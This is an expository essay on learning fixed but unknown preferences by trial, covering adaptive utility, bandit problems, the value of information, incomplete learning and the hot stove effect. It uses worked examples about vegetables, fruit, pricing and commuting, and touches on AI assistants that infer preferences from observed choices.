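# Learning a Fixed but Unknown Utility Function by Acting: Costly Trials, Lasting Pessimism and the Learning of Human Values

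## Preferences that are fixed but not yet known

Some work in economics, psychology and machine learning assumes that each person has stable preferences, but that nobody yet knows exactly what they are. The way to find out is to choose things and see how they turn out. A larger body of work in economics also treats preferences as stable, but takes for granted that people know what they like. The *principal* is the person whose preferences count. The *learner* makes the choices and revises beliefs afterwards. The learner may be the principal, or a doctor, shop or computer program acting for them.

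In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) report that one of them had never eaten celeriac until a few years earlier and expected to dislike it. When she tried it, she liked it. Otherwise, she might have avoided celeriac all her life and never found out that this was a mistake. On this account, the first bite changed her estimate of how much she liked celeriac but not her underlying taste for it.

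To put this formally, start with a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the principal values more. Suppose the learner knows its form but not all the numbers in it. For vegetables the form might be

$$u(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_n x_n,$$

where $x_i$ is the quantity of vegetable $i$ and $\theta_i$ is how much the principal enjoys a portion of it. The $\theta$s are the *utility parameters*. The learner begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the parameters before any experience. Say a portion of carrots is worth 5, which the diner knows from long habit, and that she gives celeriac a 30 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth 2. The *expected utility* of celeriac is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. (Such an average makes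 sense only if the 10 and the 2 sit on one scale. Fixing carrots at 5 and an empty plate at 0, whatever celeriac turns out to be, sees to that.)

The learner then revises the estimate from experience. Delaney and colleagues assume that one adequate portion reveals the true value at once. If a single plate is less reliable, the learner can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a celeriac lover enjoys the first plate with probability 0.8, and anyone else enjoys it with probability 0.3. After an enjoyable first plate, the chance that the diner is a celeriac lover rises from 0.30 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.21), or about 0.53, and the expected utility of the next portion rises from 4.4 to about 6.3. After a disappointing plate, the expected utility falls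 to about 2.9.

If she were choosing a single dinner, she should eat carrots, because their utility of 5 is more than the 4.4 she expects from celeriac. Her uncertainty about celeriac would make no difference. With many dinners ahead of her, eating celeriac also gives her information she can use in choosing every later one. How much the later dinners count depends on the *discount factor*, a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies utility for each period of delay. At $\delta$ = 0.9 per week, one unit of enjoyment next week counts as 0.9 today, and one unit ten weeks from now counts as about 0.35. The learner aims to maximize the discounted sum of expected utility, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \delta^t u(x_t)\right]$.

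### Learning tastes, learning facts, and changing tastes

Learning one's own tastes is easily confused with learning about the world. A diner can know how much she enjoys celeriac without knowing whether the shop stocks it, what it costs or whether it keeps for a week. Delaney and colleagues call learning about objective circumstances "institutional learning" and learning about one's own tastes "value learning", terms they take from Braga and Starmer (2005), *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. (AI researchers use "value learning" to mean a machine's learning of human values.) The same mathematics covers both kinds of learning, and they are hard to separate in practice, since a nasty first plate may be the fault of the vegetable or of the cook. But they differ in where the evidence can come from. A stranger can report the price of celeriac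 as well as anyone, but the stranger's enjoyment of it is evidence about the diner's own only so far as their tastes are alike.

Tastes that change are different from tastes that are fixed but not yet known. A man who hated olives at ten and loves them at thirty may have had no mistaken belief at either age. If tastes drift, old evidence becomes less reliable and the learner has reason to keep retrying rejected options, whereas if tastes are fixed, one good trial is enough for life. When someone switches from carrots to celeriac, an onlooker often cannot tell whether they have learned something or their tastes have changed. Delaney and colleagues add that settled habits do not prove that learning is complete either, because people who stop trying new things stop learning, and their choices look stable from then on.

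People would not need trials if they could predict what they would enjoy. Delaney and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether they can. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell concluded in 1990 that people forecast their enjoyment fairly well when the experience is familiar and immediate, while Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, reviewing the research in 2005, found systematic errors in forecasts of happiness. Untried options are unfamiliar, so forecasts are likely to be weakest where a learner would most like to rely on them.

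### Adaptive utility and discovered preferences

Herbert Simon remarked in 1955 that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Twenty years later, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot built a theory on that idea and called it *adaptive utility*. Their complaint, as they later put it in *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987), was that decision theory let people revise their probabilities when new information arrived, but not their utilities. In the 1975 version, a person compares the utility they expected from an event with the utility they got, and uses the difference to revise their expected utility function by Bayes' rule. The person's estimate changes, but the parameters being estimated can stay fixed.

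Cyert and DeGroot hoped that this would also help with the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no single expected-utility function. That seems a stretch, because learning could explain the pattern only if people learned something about their own tastes just by being offered the gambles, before either had paid out. Their account of shopping is more persuasive. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) treat sampling different goods and brands as an investment in information, and they expect consumers usually to learn their own utility functions quite precisely. Delaney and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that trying things costs something, so some goods will never be tried.

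The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) to reconcile rational choice theory with growing experimental evidence that people's choices violated it. According to Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that each individual has coherent preferences which their decisions may at first fail to reveal. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar task are prone to many kinds of bias, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. Plott called this "a process of reflection and practice", as quoted in Tufano's *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (2008). The violations are then errors, and Braga and Starmer draw out the prediction that they should disappear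 as people gain experience of the relevant kind of decision.

Plott made a claim about how people actually behave, which Kahneman and others have disputed. The people he describes may not realise that they have anything to discover about their tastes. Cyert and DeGroot described how someone who knows they are unsure of their own tastes could sensibly plan around that uncertainty. Delaney and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving Plott's stable preferences to a person who knows which of her tastes she has yet to learn and who sometimes buys a thing mainly to learn about them.

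### The vocabulary of bandits

In machine learning, a *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among options of unknown value in which the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Each choice therefore gives the learner both a payoff and information about that option. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but have different payoffs (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). In the basic version, each option, or *arm*, has a fixed distribution of payoffs, and in every round the learner pulls one arm and receives a payoff drawn from its distribution.

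The problem is hard because the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Slivkins contrasts an investor, who puts a dollar into one stock each morning and can read in the evening how every other stock did, with a news website, which shows a visitor one headline and records only whether the visitor clicked on it. Eating is like the second case. Someone who eats carrots for dinner learns nothing about whether they like celeriac, unless they have some reason to think the two tastes are related.

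*Exploitation* means choosing what looks best on present information, such as another plate of carrots. *Exploration* means choosing something to learn about it, such as a first plate of celeriac. A *greedy learner* only exploits, always picking the option with the highest current estimate. With carrots at 5 and celeriac at an estimated 4.4, a greedy diner eats carrots for ever, despite a 30 per cent chance that celeriac is twice as good.

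*Regret* measures the damage. It is the utility lost, added up over time, compared with always choosing the best option:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$. If celeriac is in truth worth 10, a hundred dinners of carrots at 5 come to a regret of 500.

A greedy learner can settle on the worse option even after trying every option. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show this with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 3/4. The learner tries each option once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, the second option gives nothing on its only trial. The learner then estimates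 the second option's value at 0 and the first's at 1/2, so it never tries the second again. Regret grows by 1/4 per round indefinitely, reaching about 250 after a thousand rounds. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to missing feedback. If the learner could see both rewards in every round, later observations would soon correct the bad first estimate, and being greedy would do no lasting harm.

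The learner's pessimism comes from bad luck in that example and from a low prior alone in the celeriac case. Either way, the learner avoids the option whose payoff would correct the error.

Bandit theorists usually want regret per round to shrink towards zero. This goal differs from maximizing the economists' discounted sum, because regret counts every round equally and compares the learner with someone who knew the best option from the start. A learner who discounts the future and reasons perfectly from an honest prior can do as well as anyone in their position could, and still incur regret in every round for the rest of their life.

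### Who chooses, and who sees the result

So far the learner has mostly been the principal, as when a diner picks her own dinner and knows firsthand how much she enjoyed it. Cyert and DeGroot study this arrangement, as do Delaney and colleagues. It is the most favourable one because the feedback reaches the learner directly.

Someone else may also choose for the principal and then see how the principal fares. In Foster and Rakhlin's recurring example, a doctor picks a treatment, observes whether the patient gets better, and uses the result when treating later patients. The doctor never learns what the other treatments would have done, so this is still a bandit problem, even though one person decides and another receives the payoff. How well it works depends on how well the doctor can measure the patient's outcome. Slivkins's news website is a similar case if it aims for clicks, which it can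 count. If it aims to give readers what they value, it is in a worse position than the doctor, because clicks are only indirect evidence of that.

An assistant is in that worse position in the remaining arrangement, where it sees only what the principal chooses or says, and never the payoff. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a robot helps a person who is trying out different ways to organise a desk. The person experiences how well each layout works, but the robot sees only which layouts the person asks for. The robot can never know more about the person's utility than a learner who saw the payoffs, and it will usually know much less.

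AI systems are nearly always in this arrangement because no instrument can measure the principal's enjoyment directly. They observe only behaviour. In an example from *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020), a streaming platform can observe every click and every film a subscriber watches, but not the preferences behind them. Language models are in a similar position. Developers commonly collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred answers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, liken this to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer someone's goals from their behaviour.

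Inferring a utility function from preferences loses information even when the principal knows what they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a machine that learns a person's taste from their stated preferences between pairs of options. However many pairs it sees, it can recover the utility function only up to transformations that preserve the order of the options. A preference for celeriac over carrots fits utilities of 10 and 5 as well as it fits 5.1 and 5. The assistant would need to know the size of that gap to judge how much a trial of celeriac was worth.

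The problem is worse when the principal is still learning her own preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people choose roughly what is best for them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues object that people may still be finding out what that is, as when someone watches films in several genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose an assistant starts with the diner's own belief that there is a 30 per cent chance celeriac is worth 10 to her, and then watches her choose carrots. If the assistant assumes that she knows her tastes and picks the better vegetable nine times in ten, it lowers that probability to under 5 per cent after one dinner and to about half of one per cent after two. But if she is a greedy learner who has never tasted celeriac, she would choose carrots whatever her true taste, so the probability should stay at 30 per cent however many dinners the assistant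 watches.

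## When an untried option is worth its cost, and when it is never tried

The greedy diner never tastes celeriac, but one who thinks ahead would. Choosing it over carrots lowers her expected utility tonight by 5 − 4.4 = 0.6. But there is a 30 per cent chance that celeriac is worth 10 to her, in which case she gains 5 at every later dinner, so knowing her taste adds an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 per later dinner. Even one later dinner is enough to justify trying celeriac if she gives it more than 0.4 times the weight of tonight's.

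Most untried things are less worth trying than this one. Delaney and colleagues use a formal model of shopping to work out which goods a person will never try, even if they plan ahead.

### A shopper with every advantage

The assumptions are chosen to make learning as easy as possible, so that carelessness or confusion cannot explain any remaining failure. The shopper's tastes are fixed, and her utility is a sum with one unknown number per good, as in the vegetable formula. Her prior may be badly wrong, but it always gives some probability to values close to the truth. She never forgets a taste she has learned.

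She shops in rounds, with the same income and prices each time, and can't save or borrow. One good, say bread, is always on sale, and she knows exactly what it is worth to her. This is the *safe option*. In any round, each of the other goods is in stock with its own fixed probability, independently of the rest.

A *trial* means consuming at least a certain minimum amount of a good. A consumer who does this learns the good's exact value, even if she eats other things at the same meal. If she consumes less, she learns nothing. In Delaney and colleagues' example, an atom of apple on the tongue does not teach anyone whether they like apples. Trying an apple also teaches her nothing about oranges.

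Learning is harder for real people, who may need several helpings of a food to learn how much they like it, or may notice only how much they enjoyed the whole meal. With some spending, such as donations to charity, they may never see how much good it did. An earlier version of the theory also covered goods with random outcomes. Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014), in *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods*, concluded that people have more trouble learning their preferences for these goods and are more likely to rank them wrongly at any given time.

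Two of the assumptions have the opposite effect, and the main result depends on them. If bread were sometimes out of stock, an untried good would on some days be the only thing on sale, and the shopper could try it without giving anything up. If a crumb were enough to learn from, the shopper could sample everything while giving up almost nothing.

### The condition for a trial

Suppose good $i$ is for sale and the shopper can afford it, but she has not yet learned her taste for it and it looks worse than the alternatives. Let $U$ be the highest expected utility she can get this round, and let $U_i$ be the highest she can get if she must first set aside money for the minimum amount of good $i$. The difference, $U - U_i$, is the *cost of a trial*. She will never buy more than the minimum just to learn her taste, because she would spend more without learning more.

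On the other side is the *value of information*, $\varphi_i$, the amount by which knowing her taste for good $i$ raises the expected utility of all her later choices, measured from the next round. A good that looks unattractive is worth trying when

$$U - U_i < \delta\,\varphi_i .$$

The value of information is never negative. Delaney and colleagues prove this by noting that a person who chooses by her true tastes cannot do worse than one who chooses by mistaken beliefs about them. The simplest case has one uncertain good, worth $\theta$, and a safe option worth $z$. A shopper who stays ignorant gets the larger of $z$ and her estimate of $\theta$. A shopper who has tried the good gets the larger of $z$ and $\theta$ itself, and on average

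$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta, z)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[\theta],\, z).$$

If the good turns out worse than bread, she goes back to bread and loses nothing further, but if it turns out better, she gains in every round when she can buy it. The two sides are equal when no possible result would change what she buys. For example, someone who is certain she prefers bread to liver gains nothing by finding out how much she dislikes liver.

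When feedback is noisy, a particular result can mislead a learner, as it did the greedy learner in Foster and Rakhlin's example, but a learner who uses Bayes' rule correctly still cannot expect to do worse by knowing more. The argument assumes that bread will still be available after the trial and that the trial changes only what she knows.

### A worked example

Say bread is worth 65 a round, and the shop starts to stock an unfamiliar fruit that is worth 80 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise. The mean is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48, so a trial costs 65 − 48 = 17. After a trial the shopper eats fruit if it is worth 80 and bread if it is not, for an average of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 65 = 68 in each later round. This is 3 more than she would get from bread alone. If she lives for ever, the discounted value of the information is

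$$3\left(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots\right) = \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 17 only if $\delta$ is above 0.85.

The fraction $\delta/(1-\delta)$ is the number of undiscounted rounds equivalent to an endless discounted future. It is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4 at 0.8. Trying the fruit is worthwhile only if there are at least 17/3 such rounds, or about 5.7, so a shopper who does not discount needs six later rounds. If the fruit is on sale only a quarter of the time, the average gain falls to 0.75 per later round and she needs 23.

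If the fruit is always on sale and her future is endless, she should try it at the first opportunity or not at all. Waiting one round leaves her 17 better off now. But in the next round she would be eating an untried fruit worth 48 on average, when she could already have been enjoying an average of 68, so she loses 20 then. Waiting is better only if 17 is more than 20$\delta$, which again means a discount factor below 0.85.

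A shopper with a discount factor of 0.8 never tries the fruit. Eating bread forever has a discounted value of 65/0.2 = 325, while trying the fruit once and then choosing the better food has an expected value of 48 + 0.8 × 68/0.2 = 320, so by her own standards she is right to refuse. But there is a 0.2 chance that the fruit is worth 80. In that case she loses 15 in every round for the rest of her life, and her discounted value is 325 when it could have been 400. In the other four cases out of five, refusing leaves her 25 better off. The possible loss of 75 is three times as large as that gain but only a quarter as likely, so refusing is better by 5 on average.

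Suppose a hundred such shoppers are each looking at a different fruit, and their shared prior is *calibrated*, meaning that its estimates are right on average across the fruits it covers. All hundred are right to refuse, but about twenty of them will eat bread all their lives when they would have preferred the fruit.

The refusal is a serious mistake when measured by regret, which involves no discounting. Over a hundred rounds, the trial loses 17 and gains an expected 297.

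### What keeps a good untried

In general, if a trial costs $c$ and knowing the good's value gains $g$ per later round on average, a shopper with an endless future tries the good when her discount factor exceeds $c/(c+g)$. Changing one feature of the example at a time gives the following:

| Change to the example | Cost of a trial | Average gain per later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
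| None | 17 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Fruit is on sale a quarter of the time | 17 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Chance of 80 is 0.1, not 0.2 | 21 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Bread is worth 75 | 27 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Half a portion is enough to learn from | 8.5 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Income buys three portions a round | 17 | 9 | 0.65 |

Delaney and colleagues prove in general that, other things being equal, a person is less likely ever to learn her taste for a good if it is rare, if she starts with a low opinion of it, if other goods look more attractive, or if a trial requires a large amount of it. They suggest that houses, jobs and life partners are extreme cases of the last kind, since people cannot try them in small amounts.

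A higher price makes a good both more expensive to try and less likely to be worth buying afterwards. If the fruit costs a quarter more than bread, then even a fruit worth 80 gives only 64 for the price of one portion of bread. No result of a trial could then change what she buys, so the value of information is zero. If the minimum amount of a good costs more than her whole income, she can never try it, so it stays unknown whatever she believes about it.

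Impatience and a short life reduce the value of information because fewer later rounds count. Low income also reduces it, because a poor shopper who discovers something she likes can buy less of it. In the table, someone who can afford three portions a round gives up the same 17 for a trial as someone who can afford one, but gains three times as much from a success. The income result holds for normal goods, which people buy more of as they grow richer. Delaney and colleagues point out that short lives and low incomes are common among people who are already disadvantaged, and that undiscovered tastes would add to their losses.

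For a good that looks worse than the safe option, a wider spread of possible values around the same mean makes a trial more attractive, because the shopper can keep buying the good if it proves better and return to the safe option if it doesn't. If the fruit's two possible values are 60 and 45, still with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the mean remains 48, but neither value beats bread, so no amount of patience would justify a trial. If the values are 112 and 32, the mean is again 48, but the average gain is 9.4 per later round, and even the shopper with a discount factor of 0.8 should try the fruit at once.

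A wide spread of possible values can put a risk-averse shopper off a good that looks better on average than the safe option. Suppose utility is the square root of the taste parameter, and the parameter is 65 for bread and either 40 or 100, with equal chances, for the fruit. The fruit's expected utility is 8.16 against 8.06 for bread, so she buys it for that reason alone. If the fruit's parameter is instead either 0 or 140, its mean is still 70, but its expected utility falls to 5.92. Trying the fruit then lowers expected utility by about 2.15 in that round and raises it by about 1.89 in each later round, so a shopper with a discount factor of 0.5 never buys it.

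The results about risk need an assumption that the axioms don't include. The axioms require each extra unit of a good to add less utility than the last. For the shopper to dislike uncertainty about her own taste, utility must also rise more and more slowly as the taste parameter increases, as a square root does. In the formula $\theta x$, the parameter is the utility of one portion, so spreading its possible values around the same mean doesn't change the expected utility of a single dinner.

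### Goods that she will try eventually

If the shopper lives forever, she is sure to try any affordable good that she expects to be better than the safe option in the amount needed for a trial. Eventually that good will be on sale with bread as the only alternative, and she will buy it even if she ignores what she could learn from it. This may take a long time. If there are ten uncertain goods and each is on sale half the time, a particular one is the only alternative to bread in one round out of 1,024 on average. She will usually have tried it before then, but the proof relies only on such a round eventually occurring.

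At the other extreme, some goods always cost more to try than the trial's discounted value, whatever else is on sale and whatever she may learn about the other goods, so she will never try them.

For goods in between, the outcome depends on luck. Delaney and colleagues imagine a shopper who expects little of rhubarb and more of kumquats, which she would like even better than she expects. If the shop has only rhubarb and bread before she has tried kumquats, she may think the rhubarb worth tasting. If she tries kumquats first and finds them worth 78, for example, then a rhubarb worth 80 would gain her only 2 on days when both are on sale, and she may never try it. Two people with the same tastes and priors can therefore end up with different diets because the shop stocked things in a different order.

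### Why choices settle without being right

The shopper's choices eventually settle down. There are finitely many goods, and her belief about each can change only once, when she first tries it. As long as there is still a good she would try in the right circumstances, those circumstances have some fixed chance of arising in every round, so with probability one her beliefs eventually stop changing. From then on she always makes the same choice from the same stock, and an observer no longer sees her pick bread over mangoes one day and mangoes over bread the next.

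Her final beliefs can still be wrong, even if that argument holds. Any affordable good that she would really prefer to bread can go untried forever if her prior for it is so low that a trial never seems worthwhile. Her choices are then steady, but she loses utility every time the shop offers only that good and bread. Delaney and colleagues argue that the expected loss per round shrinks as she learns about other goods, but need not shrink to zero. They also expect the remaining errors to tend towards pessimism.

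Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig wrote in their 2018 abstract that "preferences" stabilise. In the revised version, *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), they changed this to "choices", which is the better word because the shopper's preferences were stable from the start.

### Discounting and bad luck

Economists had shown long before that someone who learns by acting may rationally stop before finding out the truth. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts that he showed this problem is often equivalent to a two-armed bandit, with prices in place of slot machines. Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) says that a seller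 who has a finite set of prices and discounts future profit is not, in general, certain to learn it.

For example, suppose a shopkeeper sells soap at 5 and every customer buys. She considers charging 10, and thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent or 30 per cent of customers would still buy. The higher price would bring in 8 or 3 per customer, 5.5 on average, so she tries it. The first three customers all walk out. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the better case drops from one half to about 2.3 per cent. Charging 10 to the next customer would now cost her about 1.9 in expected revenue. Even if that customer's reaction were certain to reveal the truth, the information would be worth only 0.023 × 3, or about 0.07, per later customer, which adds up to about 0.6 at a discount factor of 0.9. Since this is less than the 1.9 she would lose, she goes back to charging 5 and never tries 10 again.

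If 80 per cent of customers would in fact buy, three in a row will still refuse 0.8 per cent of the time. So even with perfect reasoning, she has at least a 0.8 per cent chance of abandoning a price that would have earned her 3 more per customer for ever. A more patient shopkeeper would give up only after a longer run of refusals, but for any discount factor below 1, some finite run is enough. This can happen even under the Gittins index, the optimal rule for discounted bandits with independent arms.

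Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, also trace incomplete learning in bandit problems to discounting. Learning is *incomplete* when the learner has stopped trying new options while some values remain unknown. Delaney and colleagues attribute their own result to the opportunity cost of a trial instead, but in their model that cost leads to permanent ignorance only in combination with discounting or a limited life. In the fruit example, the cost is 17, incurred once, and the gain of 3 per round would exceed it in any long enough undiscounted future. Their shopper's prior never rules out the truth, so if an affordable good is better than bread in the amount she would have to try, she gives that possibility some probability. With an endless life and enough patience, she would test it.

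The two theories differ more in which options a learner can stay wrong about. When one trial reveals everything about an option, the shopper can stay wrong only about things she has never tried. When payoffs are noisy, a learner can also stay wrong about something she tried several times and gave up on.

### The price that teaches nothing

Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller may not escape this trap even if she has a continuous range of prices and can always try a small change. Harrison and colleagues study a similar problem in which one of two demand curves is correct. In one of their examples, the probability that a customer buys at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both curves give a probability of one half at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 can't learn from her sales which curve is correct.

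A greedy seller can get stuck there. If she gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, her expected demand is $1 - 0.5p$, and the price that maximises expected revenue is exactly 1. Sales at that price cannot change her belief, so she keeps charging it. If she knew the true curve, she would charge about 0.78 or 1.33, depending on the curve, and would earn roughly 9 or 7 per cent more. Harrison and colleagues show that a greedy seller's price can also converge to the uninformative one over time, so she can get stuck even if she starts with a different belief.

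McLennan's seller maximised discounted profit over an endless future and took full account of what she might learn. He found pairs of straight-line demand curves for which even her optimal prices converge, with positive probability, to the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues note that discounting is crucial to this result. Near the price where she would learn nothing, moving away reduces her profit now, and the benefit comes too slowly to justify the loss.

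### Which assumptions restore full learning

Learning does not always stop short of the truth. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) treats the problem generally and shows that the beliefs of a learner with an endless, discounted future settle down, but not always on the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases and incomplete learning in others. *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (Aghion, Bolton and colleagues, 1991) finds that the outcome depends largely on the local shape of the payoff function, such as whether it is smooth.

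Smoothness makes small experiments informative. Someone deciding how much sugar to put in coffee can add a few grains more or less than usual. If the change in enjoyment is free of noise, it shows which direction is better, and a smaller step risks less enjoyment while still revealing the slope. If enjoyment has a single smooth peak, she can find it this way. Small steps may not reach a jump or an isolated second peak. The choice between bread and celeriac allows no small steps, unless a crumb of celeriac is enough to judge it by.

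Delaney and colleagues cite both papers as theories in which the agent always learns everything, because she can learn from trials too small to cost anything. This goes too far as a description of the papers. Easley and Kiefer found cases where the agent learns everything and cases where she does not, and Aghion and colleagues treated eventual success as dependent on the payoff function. Such small trials would, however, lead to full learning in Delaney and colleagues' own model. In the fruit example, a portion costs 17 and the information is worth 12 to the shopper with a discount factor of 0.8, so she would try the fruit if 70 per cent of a portion were enough, and almost anyone would if one per cent were enough.

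The answer also changes if the agent accepts a policy slightly worse than the best one. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that within any chosen small distance of the optimum, some policy leads the agent to learn every parameter the data can identify. Other policies equally close to the optimum have very different long-run results. For the shopper with a discount factor of 0.8, trying the fruit today would mean a net loss of 5. If she schedules the trial for twenty rounds from now, the loss, discounted to today, is 5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.06, out of a lifetime total of 325, and she is certain to learn whether she likes the fruit. But when the twentieth round comes, the trial will again mean a net loss of 5 and she will again prefer to skip it, so she would need to bind herself in advance.

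A seller can also rule out uninformative prices. Harrison and colleagues prove that if she charges only prices at which the two demand curves differ by at least some fixed amount, her beliefs converge on the true curve exponentially fast. A changing environment can help too. The learner in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* always acts as if her current estimate were correct, and with positive probability her estimate converges to a wrong value at which further observations teach her nothing. If the true parameter drifts away from that value at the right rate, she may avoid getting stuck there. Fixed preferences don't drift, so a learner who keeps choosing the same thing gets no new surprises from them.

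### What choices reveal about experimentation

The models so far predict a learner's choices from her beliefs, but an outside observer sees only the choices and must infer the beliefs. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, asks what pattern of choices would show that someone is unsure of her own tastes and expects to learn about them by consuming things.

In his example, a commuter called Alice knows how she feels about the bus but has never taken an Uber. She thinks the bus is probably better. Tomorrow she starts a new job within walking distance, so she expects this morning's choice between the two to be her last, and she takes the bus. During the day she learns that her old job will last a few more weeks, and she goes home by Uber. Her opinion of the two has not changed, but she now expects to face the same choice many more times, so trying an Uber is worth something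 as information. An economist who inferred preferences directly from behaviour would wrongly conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning and the Uber in the evening.

To capture this, Cooke treats each choice as a pair: something to consume now, and a menu from which to choose later. Write $b$ for bus, $u$ for Uber and $w$ for walking. Alice is experimenting if she prefers

$$(b,\{w\}) \succ (u,\{w\}) \quad\text{and}\quad (u,\{b,u\}) \succ (b,\{b,u\}).$$

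She prefers the bus now if she can only walk later, but she prefers the Uber now if she will choose between the bus and Uber later. In the second case she still estimates that the bus is better, but she prefers the Uber because she can use what she learns when she chooses again.

Cooke sets out axioms on such preferences, and shows that a person who satisfies them chooses as if she were doing a particular calculation. She has in mind a set of utility functions that might be hers and a probability for each. After consuming something she learns how much utility it gave her, and discards every utility function that assigned it a different value. She then picks the best item on the later menu according to the functions that remain. For a definite first choice $c$ and a later menu $A$, the value of the pair is

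$$W(c,A) = \sum_{v} \mu(v)\left[v(c) + \delta \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}\big[v'(a)\,\big|\,v'(c)=v(c)\big]\right],$$

where $v$ runs over the possible utility functions and $\mu(v)$ is the prior probability of each. The weight $\delta$ need only be positive here, so it can exceed 1 and stand for several later commutes together. With a bus worth 65 and an Uber worth 80 or 40, as in the fruit example, Alice takes the Uber when $\delta$ is above 17/3. This is the same 5.7 rounds as before.

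The formula also allows a kind of learning that Delaney and colleagues rule out. If Alice thinks that people who like one ride service tend to like the others, she will learn something about Uber from a trip with its competitor Lyft. She might then want both the bus and Uber to be available tomorrow, even though she is taking neither today. Such connections could make a trial more valuable, because she would learn about several options at once. Delaney and colleagues warn that the connections would also give the learner more to work out, and they leave the net effect open.

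Economists usually measure people's beliefs by offering them bets on the events in question. Cooke cannot use this method, because only Alice can check whether she likes Uber, so nobody else could settle the bet. He shows that experimentation partly reveals which utility functions she considers possible, but does not fully determine her beliefs. For that, an observer needs to know her preferences over a special class of small menus that resemble financial options. The theory covers only one round of consumption followed by one later choice, so it does not show how her expectations would develop over a long series of trials.

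Preferences over menus can reveal uncertainty even in someone who never experiments. The shopper with a discount factor of 0.8 buys bread every day, and so does her neighbour, who already knows she dislikes the fruit. Suppose each had to eat the fruit today and could either commit to bread for tomorrow or keep the choice open. The neighbour would not care. The shopper would give up as much as 3 units of tomorrow's utility to keep the choice, because there is a one in five chance that she will want the fruit again.

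## Why overestimates get corrected and underestimates persist

Suppose a shopper has guessed the values of two fruits she has never eaten. She puts one at 85 and the other at 55, but both are actually worth 70 to her. Bread, the safe option, is worth 65. She buys the fruit she puts at 85, finds that it is worth 70 and corrects her estimate. She leaves the other alone, because it looks 10 worse than bread and she doesn't expect a trial to teach her enough to make up for that. Her errors have gone from +15 and −15, averaging zero, to 0 and −15, averaging −7.5. Whenever the shop has only bread and the fruit she rejected, she buys bread and gets 5 less value than the fruit would have given her.

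Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They pointed out that a learner who simply repeats what has worked will look cautious, because she drops options that seemed bad at the start, including some that are better than they seemed. The caution and resistance to change that people often attribute to character or culture can therefore also come from this way of learning.

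### The premises

When a learner overrates an option, she chooses it, and its payoffs bring her estimate down. If she underrates an option, she chooses an acceptable alternative instead and never sees the payoffs that could correct her estimate. This asymmetry weakens or disappears if she doesn't choose by her estimates, sees the payoffs of options she didn't choose, learns nothing from the payoffs she sees, or has no acceptable alternative.

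Choices don't always follow estimates. If a friend serves the shopper the fruit she put at 55, she will eat it out of politeness and find that she likes it. An inattentive learner also tries options she didn't mean to. Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly, choose imprecisely or remember their experiences less reliably. But these faults also make a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

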